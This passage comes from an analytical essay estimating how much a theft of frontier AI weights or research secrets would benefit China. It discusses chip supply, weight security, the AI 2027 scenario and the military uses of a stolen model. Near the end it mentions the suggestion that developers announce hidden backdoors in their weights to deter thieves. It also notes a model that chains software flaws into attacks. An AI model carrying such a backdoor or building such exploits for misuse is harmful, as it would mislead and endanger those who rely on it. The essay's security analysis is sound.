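| H20s imported legally, to April 2025 | 1.5 million | 94,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024–25 | 466,000 | 29,000 |
| Huawei production, 2025 | 800,000 | 50,000 |
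| Huawei production, 2026 (forecast) | 1.5 million | 94,000 |

These figures exclude earlier legal imports, chips from other Chinese manufacturers, and the H200, a more advanced Nvidia chip that Washington agreed to let China buy. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that regulatory delays on H200 shipments were helping Huawei win customers.

Ratings of Huawei's chips depend partly on how performance is measured. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an Nvidia H100, while Tom's Hardware puts the 950PR, one version of that chip, between the H100 and the H200. Much of this disagreement is probably due to the numerical precision used in the comparison. The 950PR does about as many 4-bit calculations per second as an H100 does 8-bit ones, but only half as many 8-bit calculations as the H100. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's.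 The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's researchers found an earlier chip, the Ascend 910C, performed 60% as well as an H100.

Memory speed is another weakness of the 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's expected production in 2026. When a copy of the model answers hundreds of people at once, its chips have to read nearly all the weights for each new token. Sixteen H100s can read about 54 terabytes a second, so a trillion-parameter model could write at most 54 tokens a second to each user. Sixteen 950PRs can read about 26 terabytes a second, which roughly halves the limit but doesn't affect the quality of the answers. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly to process users' questions, and a data centre could use other chips to write the answers.

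Chinese companies already use most of these chips for their own models. If the government assigned 1% of the 4.3 million chips in the table, or 43,000, to a stolen model, they could run about 2,700 copies of a model with a trillion parameters, or about 530 copies of one with five trillion. A spy agency and a company would need the same number of chips, but a single company would have trouble finding 43,000 spare ones. The chip shortage limits how many people could use a stolen model at once, but it would hardly prevent China from running one.

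China would still have much less computing capacity than the American industry. Its companies had the equivalent of 1.7 to 2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million, and guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of late 2026, no public evidence confirms that anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier model from an American developer. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters article from about the start of October, that few cases of weight theft of any kind are known. The article covers letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI how they protect their weights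 and about every known attempt by China or other adversaries to get them. The companies did not immediately comment.

Google's threat analysts have become more worried over the year. In February 2026, Google said it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced state-backed hackers. CNN reported that by September, Google's analysts were calling AI assets, including weights, "high-value targets" for espionage and extortion. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes their evidence, which includes efforts by UNC6508, a Chinese state group, to obtain AI research from academic, medical and military institutions in North America.

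Criminals have already stolen less advanced models. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes attackers who broke into a healthcare organisation, took research data and AI models it had developed itself, and threatened to publish both. Other extortionists took source code and instructions from a company that generates media with AI. Leading AI developers probably guard their models much better than ordinary organisations like these.

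The lack of a confirmed frontier theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because we might not hear about one. APT1 stayed in its victims' networks for about a year on average, and a developer that discovered a theft might keep quiet to protect an investigation or its reputation. A spy agency could also use a stolen model in secret for years.

A Chinese company would find it harder to sell a stolen model openly. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American developers can compare the weights with their own. Further training changes the weights but often leaves similarities that the owner could recognise. Users may also notice a copy. In 2024 Stanford students apologised and withdrew a model after users showed that it closely matched a Chinese one. A well-known Chinese open-weight model is therefore unlikely to be a lightly altered copy of an American frontier model, but this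 is little evidence about models that China keeps private.

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published the main public study of how to protect weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. They also defined five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states, and concluded that reaching the highest level would take much more investment over several years. The study is now two years old, so we can't use it to judge how secure any developer is today.

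Developers have long presented control over their weights as a form of protection. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it offers its most capable models through an online interface to keep control of the weights. That keeps customers from downloading the model but doesn't stop a hacker who breaks into the company's network. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its weights, including limits on how quickly data could leave the systems that held them. It said they weren't meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

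RAND later extended its framework to what it calls algorithmic insights, which include many AI research secrets. It found 44 ways an attacker could try to steal these insights from a developer, and judged the insights harder to protect than weights. A company can keep most of its staff from accessing a few large files, but its researchers have to discuss ideas with each other to do their work.

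## How much would a theft of weights or research shift the balance between states?

A country that ran a stolen model would have the same AI as its rival, at least until the rival built a better one. Some writers expect the country with the best model to dominate, while others think the number of chips a country has matters more. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power by using a new technology widely, whoever invented it.

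### The case for a turning point

The most detailed account of a decisive theft is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). In it, an American company, OpenBrain, uses its models to do more and more of its research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese leaders know that OpenBrain's current model would speed up their research by nearly 50%, but they expect only one chance to steal from the company. They therefore wait for a stronger model, Agent-2, which lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms three times as fast as it could without AI. In February 2027, thieves with an insider's credentials copy Agent-2 in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours.

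The theft matters so much in this scenario because the stolen model can help build its successor, so a small lead may grow into a large one. But the theft doesn't put China ahead. Six months later, DeepCent is running the stolen model but works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. It is two months behind, and the gap is more likely to grow than shrink. The scenario is useful for working through the consequences of a theft, but it isn't evidence that they would follow, and by its own estimate progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* also has DeepCent steal Agent-2, but it is set in the same fictional world, so it adds no independent support.

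Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a developer with one AI that did world-class research at 100 times human speed could run 10,000 copies of it. If the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The three fear a state that controlled the result could gain a "strategic monopoly" and escape nuclear deterrence, and they expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds.

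They treat the theft of weights as equal in escalation to covert attacks on a rival's training runs, and as more escalatory than ordinary spying on a developer's messages. A government that agreed might retaliate for a theft even if the thief gained little. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States responds to a theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, and the United States and China both move military forces around Taiwan.

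Hendrycks and colleagues don't think the United States should try to be the only country with capable AI. They consider it implausible that companies could keep out the most capable states, because doing so would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use such weapons. By their logic, a theft that left both superpowers with the same model might even prevent the AI monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

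### The case that chips matter more

Hendrycks and colleagues also write that a country's power will depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. A thief who copies a model doesn't get any chips. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to catch up but thought America's larger stock of chips would still give it an advantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%. Heim worked at RAND, so these two sources aren't independent, but Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites similar Federal Reserve figures of 74% and 14%. At those ratios, the United States could run five or six times as many copies of the same model as China.

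Theft also saves only some of the computing a state would need. RAND notes that even American companies spent only a fraction of their computing on training frontier models. They also need it for experiments and for serving customers, as would a thief. Building a successor to the stolen model would be especially hard. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and that by 2030 a single frontier model might need millions.

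Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by blocking chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres, and distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these policies. An advantage in computing tends to grow, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. The further ahead the leader is, the more a thief gains by copying its model, so protecting the weights becomes more important if export controls widen the American lead.

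Theft would be worth less if models came to depend on long reasoning for each answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which uses more computing each time. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A thief would also have to pay for this computing, which at a large scale could cost far more than training.

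But developers can also use long reasoning to produce training data for a new model, which then reaches similar answers more quickly. A thief who stole the new model would get those quicker answers without paying for the reasoning used to train it. Ord expects developers to use extra computing in both ways, so the shift towards longer reasoning doesn't clearly make weights less worth stealing.

### Ding's argument about adoption

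In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding studied how earlier industrial revolutions changed the balance between countries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many American industries. The United States trained many ordinary engineers who could use these methods, which mattered more than having the best scientists. Japan later led in parts of the electronics industry, but American businesses adopted computers more widely.

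Wider adoption of AI could raise a country's productivity more than stealing a better model would. Suppose 20% of a country's workers use AI, and the domestic model makes them 8% more productive, while the best foreign model would make them 10% more productive. Stealing the foreign model would raise the national productivity gain from 1.6% to 2%. Getting another 10% of the workforce to use the domestic model would raise it to 2.4%.

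Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* rates Chinese adoption more highly and identifies applications as the area where China is most likely to dominate, citing its record in advanced manufacturing, solar power and high-speed rail. Anthropic also warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

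On either view, theft would do little for the wider economy. If Chinese companies are slow to adopt AI, few of them will use the stolen model, and if they're quick, they can do nearly as well with a domestic model that is six months older. Companies also need more than weights. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that publishing a model's weights doesn't transfer the serving capacity or contractual guarantees that customers pay for.

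Ding's historical cases may be a poor guide if the most important uses of AI don't require wide adoption. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model in its own data centres and speeds up its research long before most of the economy has changed. Electricity and machine tools couldn't improve themselves this way. Ding and the people who fear a decisive theft therefore disagree mainly about whether a few data centres could give a country a lasting advantage by themselves.

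### What past espionage suggests

The Stasi study found that stolen files helped East German industries most where they were already close to West German ones. Leading Chinese AI developers are only months behind, so this suggests that they could gain a lot from theft. But a company near the frontier also has less left to gain. Roughly:

gain from theft = thief's lag × share of the lag that the stolen material removes

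Suppose one developer is 24 months behind and another is 6 months behind. Stolen research might cut the first developer's lag by 10%, because that developer lacks the skills to use most of it, and the second's by 80%. The first would gain 2.4 months and the second 4.8, so the more advanced developer would benefit more, as in East Germany. Stolen weights take much less skill to use. If they cut both lags by 90%, the gains would be 21.6 and 5.4 months, and the weaker developer would benefit more. The East German result therefore applies more to stolen research than to stolen weights.

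Kao and Tadepalli found the largest losses in industries that spend little on research, where a stolen secret may stay valuable for longer. AI developers spend heavily on research and replace their models within months, so a stolen model should lose its value quickly.

This result is even harder to apply to the balance between states, because it measures what American companies lost. A spy agency that ran a stolen model in secret might learn a great deal without taking any customers from the owner. A stolen AI model may also do research that helps to build the next model, which none of the secrets in that study could do.

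Theft could also narrow the gap by cutting the leader's revenue and therefore its research spending. The release of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives some reason to doubt that this effect would be large. Use of both open-weight and closed models grew afterward, and demand for computing didn't fall, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. A thief with few spare chips would also have trouble serving many of the leader's customers.

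### How many months is a theft worth?

A single theft advances a developer by at most the time it lags behind the leader. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind, slightly less than the average lag that Epoch AI measured, and steals the leader's best model. It immediately moves six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Three months later, its own models would have been only three months behind the stolen one, so the advantage has halved. After six months, they would have matched it, so the original advantage is gone.

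The stolen model may also speed up the developer's research, and it keeps the results:

lasting gain = increase in research speed × months of use

If research goes 20% faster for six months, the lasting gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months. The 20% is an assumption, but it is close to the 25% or so that *AI 2027* implies for the first model that China considers stealing. That model would speed up progress on algorithms by nearly 50%, and algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The benefit might fade as the developer's own models improved. If it fell steadily from 20% to zero over the six months, the lasting gain would be 0.6 months.

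The developer would gain the full 7.2 months, the original six plus the 1.2, only if it could carry the stolen model's whole advantage into its next model. Otherwise its gain would shrink from six months on the first day to about one month half a year later.

| Assumptions | Largest temporary gain | Lasting gain in research |
|---|---|---|
| One theft, six-month lag, research 20% faster | 6 months | 1.2 months |
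| The same, but with a three-month lag | 3 months | 0.6 months |
| Theft of every release for a year | 6 months, renewed with each theft | Up to 2.4 months |
| Theft of an unreleased model 12 months ahead of the thief | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| One theft that doubles research speed for six months | 6 months | 6 months |

The lag may already be shorter than six months. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* says Kimi K3 reached frontier-level capability in July 2026. A shorter lag makes theft less valuable because the thief is closer to building the same thing itself.

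Repeated theft would help more than a single theft because the thief would always have a recent model. But stolen models help less as the thief's own models get closer to them. If the thief's own research starts six months behind and gains 2.4 months a year, it would catch up in two and a half years, assuming the leader's pace doesn't change. If the increase in speed instead shrinks in proportion to the lag, the thief would still be about 2.2 months behind at that point. It would also have to break in again each time, after the victim had probably improved its security.

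An unreleased model could be a much better target than a public one. If an unreleased model is six months ahead of the public ones, a developer that trails the public models by six months is a year behind it. A model that far ahead might also speed up research by more than 20%, and the gain would then be larger than the table shows.

If the leader paused development for a year, the stolen model would remain as good as the leader's for the whole year. But a thief that kept working would have caught up in six months without the theft, so the theft would still save it only six months. If the thief normally relied on copying the leader's new models, the pause would slow its progress. At half its usual pace, it would need 12 months to catch up by itself, so the stolen model would stay useful for twice as long.

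The largest uncertainty is how much a model can speed up research. A thief could gain a lot from a stolen model and still fall further behind, because the leader has the same model and more chips. Suppose the two start at the same pace, with the thief six months behind, and the model then doubles the thief's pace and triples the leader's. Over the next six months, the thief makes what would have been 12 months of progress and the leader makes 18. The gap grows from 6 months of progress to 12, though without the theft it would have grown to 18.

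### Weights or research secrets?

Stolen research secrets usually take longer to produce a benefit than stolen weights do, but the benefit can last longer. A better training method also improves the thief's later models, and the advantage lasts until the thief would have discovered the method independently or somebody publishes it.

We can roughly convert a secret's value into months of progress. Ord cites an estimate from Epoch AI that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling about fourfold a year, because of better algorithms and cheaper computing. At that rate, a secret that halves the cost of training is worth six months of progress, and one that saves 10% is worth just under a month. The same trend makes stolen weights lose value, because the training cost that the thief avoids keeps falling. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $500 million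 in six months and $250 million in a year.

Stolen research secrets are worth little to a country without skilled researchers. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets, but Russia, unlike China, has no major AI project that can use them. Spies can also pass on research ideas for years without anyone noticing, whereas the theft of the scenario's Agent-2 model sets off an alarm the same morning. For China, a steady supply of good secrets would probably be worth more than one theft of a public model's weights. The weights would be worth more if they came from a model far ahead of anything public, or if the thief had plenty of chips but few researchers.

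### Military uses

Some military uses need only a few copies of a model, and finding flaws in software is the clearest example. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025. A spy agency could use a stolen copy to look for similar flaws in foreign systems, and 16 chips could run one copy of a trillion-parameter model. Thousands of copies could search faster, but the agency might need only one good way into a system.

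An agency that finds a software flaw with a stolen model can also exploit it until someone fixes it, even if the model is out of date by then. The model's owner can use it first to find and repair the same flaws, as the Firefox team did. This helps less with power grids and water systems, which Hendrycks and colleagues say can run unpatched software for years or decades. A theft that gave China only a six-month advantage in AI could therefore give it access to some networks for much longer.

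A state could also use a stolen model for intelligence analysis without adopting it widely. One office could run the model on the OPM records or a batch of intercepted messages, without the army having to retrain. A weapons laboratory might use it to check calculations or compare designs, but would still have to build and test the weapons.

Using AI across the armed forces takes much more than stolen weights. A military using a model to coordinate drones or choose targets also needs the drones, sensors, secure communications and trained crews. A frontier model is too large to run on a small drone, so engineers would have to connect the drone to a data centre or train a smaller model. Some of the possible superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, such as a system for finding hidden nuclear submarines, would presumably also need large sensor networks.

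Anthropic claims that a government could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for a software update to equipment that already works. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems based on DeepSeek's models. If those systems work, China's armed forces might be able to replace the DeepSeek model with a stolen one fairly quickly. But the contracts don't show that soldiers can use the systems in battle. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, where AI itself progresses very fast, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Pentagon's use of it.

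Military users would also have to worry about sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not they do. A thief might accept that risk when searching for software flaws, but would want to test the model thoroughly before letting it control weapons.

Any delay in putting a stolen model to use shortens the advantage it gives. If a state is six months behind and needs one month to put the model into service, it has a five-month advantage over waiting for its own model to become as good. If it needs 18 months to equip and train its forces, its own model will have matched the stolen one a year before the forces are ready.
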